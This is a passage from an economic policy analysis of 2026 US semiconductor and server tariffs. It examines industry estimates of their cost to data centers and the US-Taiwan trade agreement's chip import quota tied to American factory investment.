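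The performance limits probably did more to reduce the tariff's effect than the data-center exemption, which Hsiao credits. Blackwell chips, which Nvidia described as the "vast majority" of its revenue, are outside the limits, as are ordinary servers with no AI accelerators. If Trump ended the exemption and changed nothing else, the tariff would apply only to the H200s and MI325Xs that US data centers still import.

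If the administration extended the 25 percent tariff to Blackwell chips or to all servers, the cost to data centers would depend much more on whether it kept the exemption. CCIA's estimate of a 15.6 percent tax on data center spending assumes a tariff on all imported computing equipment and no exemption.

### Plans for a wider tariff

Trump told Lutnick to report by July 1, 2026, on the market for chips used in US data centers, so that he could decide whether to change the tariff. By late August the government had not published a report, The Next Web noted. But the proclamation only requires Lutnick to update the president, so he may have delivered the report privately. Since another deadline passed on July 13, Trump has been able to take further action against countries that have not reached an agreement on chips with the United States.

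On August 27 Politico reported that the administration was considering tariffs on a wider range of products containing chips, including laptops, game consoles and data center servers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* pointed out that the January exemption for data centers might end. The plan was still at an early stage. According to the Thai news site RYT9's summary of Politico's report, the administration intended to phase in the tariffs, and the details could change considerably over the following months.

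Lutnick confirmed on September 2 that he was working on new chip tariffs. In a CNBC interview reported in The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026), he called the policy "targeted" and "thoughtful". He said companies that produce in the United States would pay no tariff and others should expect one, much like the administration's approach to pharmaceuticals. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* describes the same plan as a broad tariff, which could also be accurate, since a tariff can cover many products and exempt many companies. Lutnick gave no rate, starting date or list of products, according to the Korean news site iNews24.

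He also left open whose production would count. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, and SK hynix broke ground in August on a packaging plant in Indiana that will cost more than $4 billion. But the finished server may come from an assembler in Mexico, and a cloud company may be the importer that owes the duty. TSMC's investment could exempt most Nvidia servers if relief depends on who manufactured the chip, but the same servers could owe the full tariff if it depends on the importer or the place of assembly. The US trade agreement with Taiwan partly addresses this by tying some relief to Taiwanese investment.

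The exemption was still under review on October 23, according to CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026). CCIA wants the government to keep the exemption in any wider tariff, drop the 100-megawatt test and apply the same exemption to new Section 301 tariffs.

USTR's Section 301 proposals of November 25 reportedly leave out chips and servers, but this gives data center builders little reassurance. Trump usually exempts a product from his country-wide tariffs when he covers it under Section 232, according to White & Case, so the administration may have left out servers because it plans to tax them under Section 232 instead.

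### Orders and building plans under uncertainty

Three articles warn about the effects of this uncertainty, but none identifies a project that a company has delayed or moved because of the tariff plans. The Next Web argues that companies planning US data centers have to rely on an assumption about the exemption, and that a tariff on complete servers could change where they build. Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops* reports that technology groups expect higher hardware costs to slow construction. *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026), from China's state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts who expect tariffs to distort investment decisions.

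Companies made large commitments in mid-2026, which suggests that they were not waiting for an answer. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the quarter to July 26, during which Lutnick's deadline passed. In August, the month of the Politico report, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of payments for a data center campus in Ohio that will have about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment. OpenAI will lease the campus for 20 years. The first building is due to open in Nvidia's 2029 financial year, which starts in early 2028, so nobody knows what tariff will apply to its servers.

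Imports also kept growing in value. CCIA found that the value of processing units imported from Mexico more than doubled in the year to August 2026, while the number of units fell by 24 percent. CCIA takes this as evidence that servers have become more expensive, not that the United States is importing more computing equipment. But a unit can be anything from a small server to a rack full of GPUs, so fewer units can still contain more computing power.

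These figures can't show how much companies would have ordered without the threat of a tariff. Nvidia's commitments are for customers worldwide, and some importers may have bought early to avoid a future duty.

Whether it makes sense to buy early depends on how likely the tariff is and how soon the equipment can be used. Suppose a cloud company could import a $4 million rack six months before it has a building ready. If the rack has a useful life of five years, the company loses a tenth of that life, worth $400,000. Interest at 8 percent a year adds $160,000, for a total of $560,000. A 25 percent tariff would cost $1 million if the buyer bore all of it, so importing early is worthwhile only if the company thinks the tariff has at least a 56 percent chance of starting within those six months. If the building is ready and the rack can be used immediately, there is little reason to wait, but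 the shortage makes it hard to get equipment ahead of schedule.

Any rush of orders in late 2026 will be hard to attribute to tariffs, because buyers may also be trying to avoid a price rise. The Next Web (2026) reported that Nvidia had told customers to expect server prices to rise by more than 15 percent in early 2027. On a $4 million rack, that is an increase of more than $600,000, enough to justify buying six months early even if no tariff comes.

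## What removing the data-center exemption would cost

The January tariff covers so few chips that ending its data-center exemption would cost little unless the administration also taxed other chips and servers. CCIA, CSIS and ITIF have each modeled a wider tariff, and all three argue against it. CCIA represents technology companies, including some that would pay the duty, and it funded the CSIS brief.

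In June 2026, CCIA estimated that a 25 percent tariff on all imported chips and computing equipment would add 15.6 percent to the cost of a US data center. Companies would then cancel, delay or move abroad about 20 percent of the capacity they had planned for 2026 to 2030, worth $450 billion.

### The 15.6 percent tax

The effective tax on data-center spending is the tariff cost per dollar spent, after allowing for what comes from abroad and what the tariff covers. CCIA multiplies three numbers:

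**effective tax = IT share × imported share × tariff rate = 0.78 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 15.6 percent**

Of every $100 spent on a data center, $78 goes to servers, storage and networking equipment. Imports account for $62.40 of that, and a 25 percent duty on $62.40 is $15.60.

The 78 percent is the IoT Analytics figure for 2024. The 80 percent is the midpoint of a 70 to 90 percent range that CCIA takes from a World Trade Organization forecast. The Next Web considers the 80 percent the most important assumption and objects that it is an estimate, not a customs figure. But any value in that range keeps the tax between 13.7 and 17.6 percent.

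A mismatch between two sources affects the estimate about as much. CCIA applies a tax of 15.6 percent of spending to $2.25 trillion, which is McKinsey's $2.7 trillion forecast for the US buildout minus a sixth for 2025. But McKinsey also counts land, construction labor and power generation, so servers, storage and networking make up only 65.5 percent of its total. Using that share lowers the tax to 13.1 percent and the five-year duty, before any cancellations, from $351 billion to $295 billion.

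An estimate from customs data is lower still. Hsiao counted $143.2 billion of processing units in the first half of 2026, or about $286 billion a year, and a 25 percent duty on that would be $72 billion. Moody's, the ratings agency, projects that companies will spend $700 billion building US data centers in 2026, according to Industrial Info Resources, which tracks industrial construction. The duty would be about 10 percent of that spending. This estimate is probably too low because it leaves out storage, switches and separately imported parts, though some of the processing units went to buyers other than data centers. A range of 10 to 16 percent seems fair if buyers bear the whole tariff.

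### From a tax to lost data centers

CCIA divides the planned spending among three kinds of builder and assumes a different loss for each. The dollar figures here come from applying its percentages to the $2.25 trillion.

| Builder | Share of planned spending | Assumed loss | Spending lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers paying from their own cash | 60% | 10% | $135 billion |
| Debt-financed developers and AI companies | 30% | 40% | $270 billion |
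| Other companies, including those that rent out shared space | 10% | 20% | $45 billion |
| Total | 100% | 20% | $450 billion |

CCIA gives a reason for each loss rate but no calculation linking a 15.6 percent tax to losses of 10, 40 or 20 percent. It expects hyperscalers to slow the later phases of their projects but rarely to abandon sites already under construction. Debt-financed developers such as CoreWeave and Crusoe are more vulnerable because they borrow against future income. Their investors typically expect yearly returns of 11 to 19 percent, and CCIA argues that the tax would wipe out roughly all of those returns.

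Suppose a developer builds a data center for $100, borrows $70 of it at 8 percent interest and makes a yearly profit of $4.50, or 15 percent, on its own $30. The tariff adds $15.60 to the cost of equipment that lasts about five years, so the developer has to recover about $3.10 more each year. If it borrows 70 percent of the extra cost, it also pays about $0.90 more in interest each year. Its yearly profit falls to about $0.50.

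That assumes the rent stays the same. A developer that has already signed a long lease can't raise the rent, but one that hasn't can ask for more, and its US competitors face the same tariff. It would need about $4.70 more a year in rent to restore its 15 percent return. Some customers would probably pay that, since they are competing for scarce computing capacity. If developers canceled, delayed or moved 20 percent of their projects instead of 40 percent, the total loss would fall from 20 percent to 14 percent, or $315 billion.

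CCIA's only example of a large developer project that failed is the cancellation of 600 megawatts at Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, in March 2026. This example shows that financial strain can stop a big project, but not how many projects a tariff would stop.

The 20 percent figure also implies that companies would cut their spending overall. If they spent what they had planned, a 15.6 percent price increase would reduce what they could build by 13.5 percent. Under CCIA's assumptions, hyperscalers would spend about 4 percent more than planned and build 10 percent less, while debt-financed developers would spend 31 percent less than planned.

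The inputs to the model vary a lot in quality:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| IT share of spending | 78% | Market data for 2024 |
| Imported share | 80% | Midpoint of a published range |
| Tariff rate | 25% | Current rate, assumed to apply to far more products |
| Pass-through | Nearly 100% | Assumption |
| Planned spending | $2.25 trillion | McKinsey forecast, adjusted by CCIA |
| Split among builders | 60/30/10% | CCIA's rough estimate |
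| Capacity lost | 10/40/20% | CCIA's judgment |
| US output lost per dollar of lost investment | About $1 | Calculation with an assumed multiplier |

In the last row, CCIA converts $450 billion of lost investment into $90 billion of lost output a year, or 0.29 percent of US GDP. It estimates that each dollar of data center spending directly adds 65 cents to US output, multiplies this by 1.7 for knock-on effects to get $1.10, and rounds down to $1. It then uses a standard rule relating output to unemployment to estimate that 243,000 jobs are at risk.

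But the 65 cents includes the profits that Nvidia and other US chip designers earn on chips made abroad. If a canceled American order goes to a data center in Norway instead, Nvidia still earns its profit. Excluding those profits, only about 38 cents of each dollar is US output, and the yearly loss falls from $90 billion to about $58 billion.

### Why the estimate doubled in October

In October 2026 CCIA raised its estimate to $900 billion of investment at risk from 2027 to 2031. The yearly cost rose to $180 billion, or 0.56 percent of GDP, and the number of jobs at risk rose to 474,000. The tax was still 15.6 percent, and the increase comes mainly from a larger forecast of data center spending. That forecast must be about $4.5 trillion if CCIA still assumes a 20 percent loss.

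The June forecast was clearly too low. Moody's put US data center investment at $387 billion in 2025 and projected $820 billion for 2027. Its projections for 2026 and 2027 alone add up to two-thirds of CCIA's five-year figure of $2.25 trillion. Some of the growth reflects higher prices for memory and servers, however, so the amount of compute at risk grows more slowly than the spending at risk.

CCIA also warned in October that new Section 301 tariffs could have the same effect as a wider Section 232 tariff. That has since become less likely. USTR's November proposals exclude IT equipment regardless of its use, as 안 (2026) reported in the South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*, so importers would not have to prove that a server was going to a data center.

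### The four CSIS scenarios

CSIS estimates the effect of 25, 50 and 100 percent tariffs using only the value of the chips in data centers, which it puts at $1.44 trillion of the $2.7 trillion US buildout through 2030. Its most prominent results are for a 100 percent tariff, which it does not expect. A tariff on servers would normally also apply to their metal, boards and power supplies, so the method leaves out part of the cost.

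**Scenario A taxes all imported chips and every product that contains them.** CSIS notes that the United States imports 60 percent of the semiconductors it uses and concludes that 60 percent of data center chips would become more expensive. But its estimate of the buildout's cost rises by $1.44 trillion, to $4.14 trillion, as if the tariff applied to every chip. If the tariff applied to only 60 percent of them, the cost would rise by 0.60 × $1.44 trillion, or about $0.86 trillion, which is 32 percent instead of 53 percent.

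The higher figure could still be more accurate. The 60 percent figure is an average across all kinds of chips, and the US imports more than 95 percent of its servers. If it also imported 95 percent of its data center chips, a 100 percent tariff would cost $1.37 trillion. CSIS would have to drop its 60 percent figure to make that argument.

**Scenario B exempts loose chips but taxes products containing them.** The exemption reduces the cost by only about 20 percent, because roughly 80 percent of imported chips arrive inside other goods. CSIS expects Scenario B to encourage companies to assemble servers in the United States, but only after several years.

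**Scenario C exempts Taiwan.** CSIS subtracts Taiwan's 44.2 percent share of US logic chips from the 60 percent of chips that the United States imports, which leaves 15.8 percent to tax. But it then raises chip costs by 31.6 percent, twice that share, and applies the increase to $1.2 trillion of chips instead of $1.44 trillion, which gives $379 billion. The stated method would give $228 billion (0.158 × $1.44 trillion).

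The subtraction may also be wrong, because 44.2 percent may be Taiwan's share of US logic chip imports rather than of all the logic chips Americans use. In that case, the tariff would still apply to 55.8 percent of imported logic chips, or 33.5 percent of all the logic chips Americans use, and would cost $482 billion.

Scenario D exempts companies that manufacture in the United States or plan to. CSIS expects almost no added cost, since TSMC, Nvidia and the large cloud companies would all qualify.

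| Scenario | CSIS result, 100% tariff | Recalculated, 100% tariff | Recalculated, 25% tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: all chips and products | $1.44 trillion | $864 billion | $216 billion |
| B: loose chips exempt | About 20% less than A | $691 billion | $173 billion |
| C: Taiwan exempt | $379 billion | $228 billion | $57 billion |
| D: companies with US operations exempt | Minimal | No figure | No figure |

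In the recalculated Scenario A, a 25 percent tariff adds 8 percent to the cost of the buildout, about half of CCIA's estimate. CCIA assumes a higher import share and applies the tariff to the whole server.

The plan that Lutnick reportedly favors resembles Scenario D but is less generous. According to Tom's Hardware, it would limit each company's duty-free chip imports to a volume based on the US production the company has promised. A quota that covered half of a company's imports would cut its average tariff from 25 percent to 12.5 percent. But the company would still owe 25 percent on each chip beyond the quota, and it would use that rate when deciding whether to expand.

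### What ITIF's model measures

ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports*, also from June 2026, estimates the effect on the whole US economy. Its main input is a price elasticity of demand of 1.15, meaning that buyers purchase 1.15 percent less when prices rise by 1 percent. ITIF took an estimate of 1.3 for information and communications technology (ICT) and lowered it because businesses respond less to prices than consumers do. For a 25 percent tariff, the calculation has four steps:

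1. The average tariff on chips rises by 22.6 percentage points, from 2.42 percent, and ICT prices rise by 22.6 percent.
2. Purchases fall by 26 percent, which is $12.5 billion of the $48.1 billion of chips imported in 2025.
3. The loss equals 3.2 percent of the country's ICT equipment, which ITIF values at $396 billion.
4. Each 1 percent of equipment lost reduces GDP by 0.06 percent, so growth falls by 0.19 percent in the first year.

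| Tariff | ICT price increase | First-year fall in ICT purchases | GDP growth lost, first year | GDP growth lost, tenth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.6% | $4.2 billion | 0.06% | 0.17% |
| 25% | 22.6% | $12.5 billion | 0.19% | 0.60% |
| 50% | 47.6% | $26.3 billion | 0.40% | 1.94% |

ITIF puts the cumulative loss from a 25 percent tariff at $1.6 trillion over ten years, or $4,825 per person.

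The model is of little use for data centers. It covers only loose chips, but in just six months the servers and other processing units that Hsiao counted were worth three times as much as those chips. The previous year's version, ITIF's *Short-Circuited*, acknowledges that leaving out products with chips inside "only paints a fraction of the picture". The model also raises the price of all ICT by the full tariff, as if a laptop or a robot consisted entirely of imported chips. These errors push its estimates in opposite directions, but there is no reason to think they cancel out.

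The equipment figure is a bigger problem. ITIF derives it from the equipment of US manufacturers, and it is barely more than what companies invested in US data centers in 2025 alone. ITIF also expects the stock of equipment to shrink by 13.8 percent in the first year of the tariff. That figure follows if 22.8 percent of the stock wears out and only the remaining $35.6 billion of chip imports replace it. But by the same calculation, the stock would shrink by 10.7 percent without the tariff, so the tariff accounts for only about 3 percentage points. The ten-year losses are probably too high because the model compares the lost purchases with a stock that keeps shrinking.

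The elasticity is more useful than the GDP results. With an elasticity of 1.15, CCIA's 15.6 percent tax would reduce purchases by 18 percent, or by 20 percent with the original elasticity of 1.3. CCIA's total is therefore plausible for a market where supply can adjust, even though its loss rates are guesses.

### Smaller tariffs and partial pass-through

The next table varies the assumptions, starting from CCIA's 78 and 80 percent. The third column assumes companies keep their planned budgets, and the fourth uses ITIF's elasticity. The last column shows CCIA's own estimates, where it made them, with its GDP losses converted back into a share of planned capacity.

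| Tariff design | Added cost of a data center | Capacity lost with fixed budgets | Capacity lost with elasticity of 1.15 | CCIA's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% on everything | 15.6% | 13.5% | 18% | 20% |
| 25%, half passed through | 7.8% | 7.2% | 9% | none |
| 10% on everything | 6.2% | 5.9% | 7% | 10% |
| 25%, servers exempt | 4.7% | 4.5% | 5% | 8% |
| 10%, half passed through | 3.1% | 3.0% | 4% | none |
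| 10%, servers exempt | 1.9% | 1.8% | 2% | 4% |

If buyers bore only half of the tariff, the loss would be roughly halved, and Nvidia and its suppliers would pay the other half through lower prices. Half pass-through is well within the range that the shortage and Nvidia's margins allow.

CCIA's estimates of lost capacity fall more slowly than the tax does. Each percentage point of tax removes about 1.3 percent of planned capacity when the tax is 15.6 percent, compared with about 1.9 percent when it is 1.9 percent. This is odd if the main danger is that a large cost increase makes developers' projects unprofitable all at once, because a small increase should then do proportionally less damage.

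If CCIA is right, exempting servers would remove about 70 percent of the tax on data centers, slightly more than the 60 percent removed by cutting the rate to 10 percent. The IoT Analytics shares suggest an even larger reduction, to a tax of about 3.3 percent, because only storage and networking equipment would remain taxable. But the exemption would favor importing finished servers from Mexico over importing chips to assemble servers in Texas, because the chips would still be taxed. CSIS's *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States' $3 Trillion AI Buildout*, an earlier commentary on Trump's proposal for a 100 percent tariff, warned that taxing chips alone would encourage imports of finished electronics.

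A 100 percent tariff could raise the cost of AI servers by 50 to 75 percent, according to the same commentary. Large cloud companies might absorb this increase for a while, but AI labs with budgets under $10 million could not. If the effect scales proportionally, a 25 percent tariff would raise the cost by about 12 to 19 percent. A lab that rents its computing would pay only the part of the increase that the cloud company passed on.

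### Compute lost and compute moved abroad

CCIA's 20 percent figure combines projects that companies would cancel, delay beyond 2030 or build in another country. All three reduce US investment before 2031, but only cancellation and delay reduce the world's compute. CCIA expects outright cancellations only among debt-financed developers, which account for $270 billion of its $450 billion total. An unknown part of that $270 billion is delays and relocations, as is all of the remaining $180 billion.

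While chips are scarce, much of the computing capacity that the US loses to a tariff is likely to move abroad. Suppose the world can make 100 accelerators and American data centers would normally buy 75 of them. A tariff leads them to buy 20 percent fewer, which frees 15. If foreign buyers take all 15 at a slightly lower price, the world still has 100 accelerators, and the US share falls from 75 percent to 60. If five of the 15 sit in storage because no building has power for them, the world temporarily has 5 percent less compute in use.

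Over a longer period, the tariff could reduce total supply, because suppliers that receive lower prices have less reason to add production lines. But profits on accelerators and memory are large, so most of the planned expansion would probably still make money.

CCIA names Canada, Ireland, the Nordic countries and the Gulf as the likely destinations for data centers that move abroad. An American AI company can train a model in Norway almost as easily as in Virginia, so the move would not necessarily leave it with less compute. But it would defeat the administration's aim of having the computing done in the United States, where data centers would also provide construction jobs and local tax revenue.

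Many projects will fail even without a tariff. Fortune (2026) reported that local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 US data center projects, worth $156 billion, in 2025. That is more than the $90 billion a year in CCIA's June estimate, yet Moody's still raised its 2026 spending forecast for six large US cloud companies to $785 billion. Some blocked projects will move to another site. The $156 billion and $90 billion figures also overlap, since a tariff can't stop a project that residents have already stopped.

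CCIA cites a Bloomberg report that almost half of the US data centers planned for 2026 face delays from supply problems, and argues that a tariff would add to the strain. A tariff would make servers more expensive, but that wouldn't necessarily further delay a site that already has to wait a year for electrical equipment.

### The case for the tariff

The administration argues that dependence on imported chips is dangerous and that companies need a reason to build factories in the United States. Taiwan has 92 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips, by CCIA's own account, so a war, a blockade or a major earthquake there could stop the American buildout far more completely than a tariff could. CSIS, which opposes a blanket tariff, agrees that the United States has a security interest in reducing its dependence on geopolitical adversaries.

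None of the three models includes the value of a safer supply. If a cutoff would cost the United States $2 trillion, a policy that costs $90 billion a year would be worth having if it lowered the yearly chance of a cutoff by at least 4.5 percentage points. If a cutoff would cost $10 trillion, a reduction of 0.9 points would be enough. The benefit would take time to arrive, because a US chip factory takes more than three years on average to go from permitting to first production, by CSIS's estimate.

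CCIA's estimate of lost investment also leaves out the tariff revenue. If companies still built 80 percent of what they had planned, the government would collect about $281 billion over five years under CCIA's assumptions. Data center owners and their suppliers would bear that cost, but the money would stay in the United States and could pay for chip factories.

A 25 percent duty could create a very strong incentive to manufacture in the United States. The duty on a $35,000 accelerator would be $8,750, while its processor dies cost only about $900 to make. If American dies cost twice as much but made the accelerator exempt, the buyer would save more than $7,800. Exempting data centers removes this incentive for the customers who buy most of Nvidia's chips. But 25 percent is probably far more than necessary, because a duty of about 3 percent would cover the extra $900. Above that rate, American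 production is limited by how fast companies can build factories.

Baxtel's *Trump Admin Considers Semiconductor Tariffs On Data Center Servers* quotes White House spokesperson Kush Desai as saying that Trump's policies had "already secured hundreds of billions of dollars of investments" in chip manufacturing. The timing makes it hard to credit tariffs with most of that investment. CSIS cites $630 billion of commitments across 140 projects, but ITIF had already counted $540 billion by May 2025, eight months before the chip tariff began. CSIS attributes more than half a trillion dollars to the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidizes chip factories. Tariff threats may have encouraged some of the later commitments.

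ITIF would rely on subsidies alone and extend the 35 percent tax credit for chip factories, which is due to expire at the end of 2026. CCIA argues that the data centers built now will need replacement chips later, which will guarantee a market for future American factories. As a compromise, CSIS proposes exempting chips for US data centers for five years, then phasing in tariffs as American factories reach set levels of output. For this to work, chip buyers would have to believe that the tariffs were coming, but the legal basis for US tariffs changed twice in 2026 alone.

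## The US trade agreement with Taiwan and the cost of making chips in Arizona

In January 2026 the United States promised that Taiwanese companies building American chip factories could import some chips free of Section 232 tariffs. By late November the trade agreement based on that promise had not entered into force, and the United States had not imposed the broad chip tariff that would make the promise valuable. TSMC is building in Arizona anyway, though it costs more than building in Taiwan.

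### What the two sides agreed

The deal consists of a memorandum of understanding, signed on January 15, and an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, signed on February 12. The American Institute in Taiwan and its Taiwanese counterpart signed both because the United States and Taiwan have no formal diplomatic relations.

Under the memorandum, Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet*. Taiwan will also provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees to help its companies borrow for further projects. It will have to pay out on these guarantees only if borrowers fail to repay. Taiwan's Central News Agency reported that by June, 15 banks had put up $1.375 billion for the first phase of the guarantees. That is about half a percent of the target.

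The trade agreement sets a general tariff on Taiwanese products of 15 percent or the ordinary US duty, whichever is higher, according to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. Taiwan had faced a rate of 20 percent since August 2025. In return, Taiwan will remove or reduce 99 percent of its tariff barriers and plans to buy $84.8 billion of American fuel, aircraft and power equipment from 2025 to 2029. The Taipei Times reported that 2,072 products, nearly 20 percent of Taiwan's exports to the United States, would owe only the ordinary duty.

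The 15 percent cap protects chips less than it seems to. Commerce's fact sheet also caps Section 232 tariffs at 15 percent for Taiwanese auto parts and timber, but it lists no such cap for semiconductors, which instead get the import quota and a promise of preferential treatment.

### How a factory earns duty-free imports

While a Taiwanese company is building a US chip factory, it may import up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties. After the factory is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity.

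Suppose a company builds a factory that can process 20,000 wafers a month, and its American customers need chips from 60,000.

| Wafers per month | During construction | After completion |
|---|---|---|
| Made in the United States | 0 | 20,000 |
| Imported duty-free | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| Imported beyond the quota | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The company can supply 50,000 wafers' worth of chips duty-free in both periods, because the new factory's output exactly replaces the lost quota. It therefore has little tariff reason to finish quickly, particularly if its American wafers cost more to make. However, the larger quota lasts only for an "approved construction period", which limits how long the company can benefit from building slowly.

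With a broad 25 percent tariff, the quota could easily pay for the higher cost of an American factory. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $17,000 per wafer, the duty would be $4,250. Each American wafer would avoid that duty and exempt 1.5 imported ones, saving $10,625 in all. TSMC's production costs are about a third of its revenue, so a $17,000 wafer costs roughly $5,700 to make. If making it in the US cost 50 percent more, the extra cost would be $2,850. A tariff of about 7 percent would cover that, assuming TSMC would otherwise bear the duty and had enough imports to use the whole quota.

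The saving would be much larger if the quota covered finished accelerators. One wafer provides processors for about 19 B200s, which together sell for about $665,000 and would incur $166,000 in duty. The fact sheet doesn't explain how to count a chip that enters the country inside a server, or whether TSMC could pass its quota to the server maker or cloud company that imports the product.

Other terms are unsettled. BowerGroupAsia's *Taiwan Secures Favorable US Tariff Terms as Semiconductor Investments Expand*, an analysis by a consulting firm, describes the quota as covering materials and equipment, while Commerce describes it as relief for chipmakers' imports in proportion to their production capacity. Commerce promises a lower tariff on imports beyond the quota during construction but doesn't give the rate, which Taiwan wanted set at 15 percent. In June, Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun,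 asked Washington to settle the quota and the list of exemptions before imposing any broad chip tariff, and said that the later the tariff came, the better for Taiwan.

The quota resembles the reductions proposed for the second phase of the January chip tariff. The law firm Cassidy Levy Kent writes in *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026) that it is unclear whether a broader tariff would keep the present exemptions, including the one for data centers. If it did, TSMC's largest customers would be exempt without the quota, which would matter mainly for phones, cars and other products.

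### Signed but not in force

The trade agreement lost part of its legal basis eight days after it was signed, when the Supreme Court struck down the emergency-powers tariffs. The agreed 15 percent rate was supposed to combine the ordinary duty with one of those tariffs. On March 3 Taiwan's premier, Cho Jung-tai, was still waiting for Washington to clarify the agreement's status, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan-U.S. trade deal still awaiting U.S. notification* (2026).

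For a few months, the US charged lower tariffs on many Taiwanese goods than the agreement allowed. Taiwan's central bank (2026) gives the Section 122 rate as 10 percent and the legal ceiling as 15 percent, whereas Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal describe a uniform 15 percent tariff. At the 10 percent rate, the total tariff on a product with an ordinary duty of 2 percent would have been 12 percent, compared with 15 percent under the agreement.

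The Section 301 proposals of November 2026 would restore the 15 percent cap on a new legal basis. Cheng said on November 26 that Taiwan would send the agreement and the memorandum to its legislature together after the United States finished the Section 301 process and confirmed the rate, the Taiwanese news site Newtalk reported. She expects a final rate in early 2027, with 2,232 products exempt, 郭 (2026) reported in *美301產能調查出爐 對台關稅適用15%不疊加* for Taiwan's Public Television Service.

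Global Taiwan Institute's *What's In the New US-Taiwan "Agreement on Reciprocal Trade"?* (2026) calls approval by Taiwan's legislature the agreement's greatest challenge. Opposition parties lead the legislature, and BowerGroupAsia points to concern in Taiwan that moving chip production abroad will hollow out the island's main industry.

The United States has already applied some of the terms. In late May it announced tariff relief backdated to May 1, Taiwan's Public Television Service reported, including a 15 percent limit on auto parts tariffs and exemptions for products made from steel and aluminum. The relief did not cover semiconductors.

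### Korea's terms

South Korea has the same 15 percent tariff ceiling and has pledged $350 billion of investment in the United States. Korean goods are already subject to a 12.5 percent forced-labor duty, and the November proposals could add up to 2.5 percentage points, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026).

In a joint fact sheet from November 2025, the United States said it intended to give Korea Section 232 tariff terms on chips no less favorable than those in any later agreement covering at least as much chip trade. Taiwan's agreement is the obvious candidate, but the US government decides whether an agreement qualifies, and the clause contains no quota formula.

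The same formula as Taiwan's might help Korea's memory makers very little, because it rewards US production capacity and their main American projects are not memory factories. NIST, the Commerce Department agency that helped run the chip subsidies, described Samsung's Texas project in 2024 as making advanced logic chips, with some packaging. SK hynix's Indiana plant will package HBM, according to NIST. The quota is 2.5 times US capacity, so if only wafer production counts, these projects would earn no quota for memory. If packaging counts, SK hynix could earn one.

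Most HBM reaches the United States inside accelerators packaged in Taiwan, so the tariff treatment of those accelerators may matter more to SK hynix than its own quota. Ordinary memory is more exposed to tariffs when it enters the country as separate modules.

### What TSMC is building

In July 2026, TSMC pledged another $100 billion for Arizona, bringing its total there to $265 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) presents the increase as a result of the January deal. On TSMC's earnings call that month, C.C. Wei attributed the increase mainly to demand from American customers, though he also thanked federal, state and city governments for their support.

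Both explanations are plausible, since a company that expects to need more factories has good reason to build some where they might earn tariff relief. But the other $165 billion predates the agreement, so the deal can't account for most of the total. Taipei Times' *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026) reported that Lutnick expected Taiwan to announce a further $20 billion to $30 billion under the agreement.

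Wei said the new money would pay for probably four or more additional factories, including packaging plants, on a schedule that depends on the market. In Zhang Yaqi's transcript of the October call, Wei said workers had finished the building for TSMC's second Arizona wafer factory and were installing machines. He said volume production of 3-nanometer chips there was due in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of the earlier plan. TSMC is also studying sites in Texas.

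CSIS estimates that American chip factories usually take about a year and a half longer than Taiwanese ones to get from permitting to first production. It also warns that 67,000 of the 115,000 new jobs the US industry needs to fill by 2030 could stay empty for lack of workers.

### How much more an American chip costs

Published estimates of the cost gap range from less than 10 percent to 50 percent. CSIS finds that a factory for mature logic chips costs 10 percent more to build in the United States than in Taiwan and 35 percent more to run, even after subsidies. It also quotes TSMC's retired founder, Morris Chang (whom it calls the chief executive), as saying that each chip costs 50 percent more to produce in Arizona. Chang gave that figure in 2022, before the Arizona plant had begun volume production, and drew on TSMC's experience at an older factory in the Pacific Northwest.

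The research firm TechInsights reached a much lower figure for TSMC's advanced Arizona plant in 2025. It estimated that the cost of processing a wafer there was less than 10 percent higher than in Taiwan, because most of the cost is machinery, which costs about the same everywhere, and wages are a tiny share.

| Estimate | What it compares | US cost relative to Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Building a mature-chip factory, after subsidies | 10% higher |
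| CSIS | Running a mature-chip factory, after subsidies | 35% higher |
| Chang | Production cost per chip | 50% higher |
| TechInsights | Processing an advanced wafer in Arizona | Less than 10% higher |

Much of the disagreement comes from how much of the cost is machinery and buildings. Suppose depreciation on them is $60 of every $100 spent making a wafer in Taiwan. With CSIS's percentages, depreciation in the United States is $66 and the other costs rise from $40 to $54, for a total of $120, a gap of 20 percent. If depreciation were only $30 of the $100, the gap would be 27.5 percent. An advanced factory, whose machines are very expensive, should therefore have a smaller gap than a mature one.

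How much of its capacity a factory uses can matter even more. If the American factory in the first example runs at half capacity, it spreads the same depreciation over half as many wafers. Depreciation rises to $132 per wafer and the total cost to $186, which is 86 percent more than in Taiwan. A new plant can therefore look very expensive for a year or two without having a large permanent disadvantage.

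TSMC's accounts offer a check on these estimates. In July the company expected its overseas factories to take 2 to 3 percentage points off gross margin in the early years and 3 to 4 points later. By October it had lowered the estimate for 2026 to nearly 2 points, thanks to cost savings and the company's larger overall size, but still expected 3 to 4 points over the next several years as more US factories start up. The cost gap behind those numbers depends on how much of TSMC's revenue comes from overseas:

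**margin points lost = overseas share of revenue × production cost in Taiwan, in cents per dollar of revenue × cost gap**

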